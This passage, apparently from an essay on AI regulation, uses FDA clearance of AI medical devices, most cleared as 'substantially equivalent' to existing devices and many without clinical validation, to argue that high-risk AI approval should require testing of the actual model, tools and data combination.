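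Medical devices show how approval before release works in practice. By September 2024 the FDA had cleared close to 1,000 devices that use AI, according to Fortune (2024). About 97% went through a faster procedure, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Researchers found that 43% of the devices had no clinical validation data. Companies may have tested these devices on old patient records, but nobody had shown how they performed with real patients.

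Samuel Massengill had defended the elixir in much the same way. Similarity is a reasonable guide for a new hip implant made of the same metal as the last one. It is a much weaker guide for AI, since the same set of skills helped some models and hindered others in Cheng and colleagues' tests. An approval rule for high-risk AI would need to require results from the actual combination of model, tools and data, and new results whenever the supplier changes any of them.
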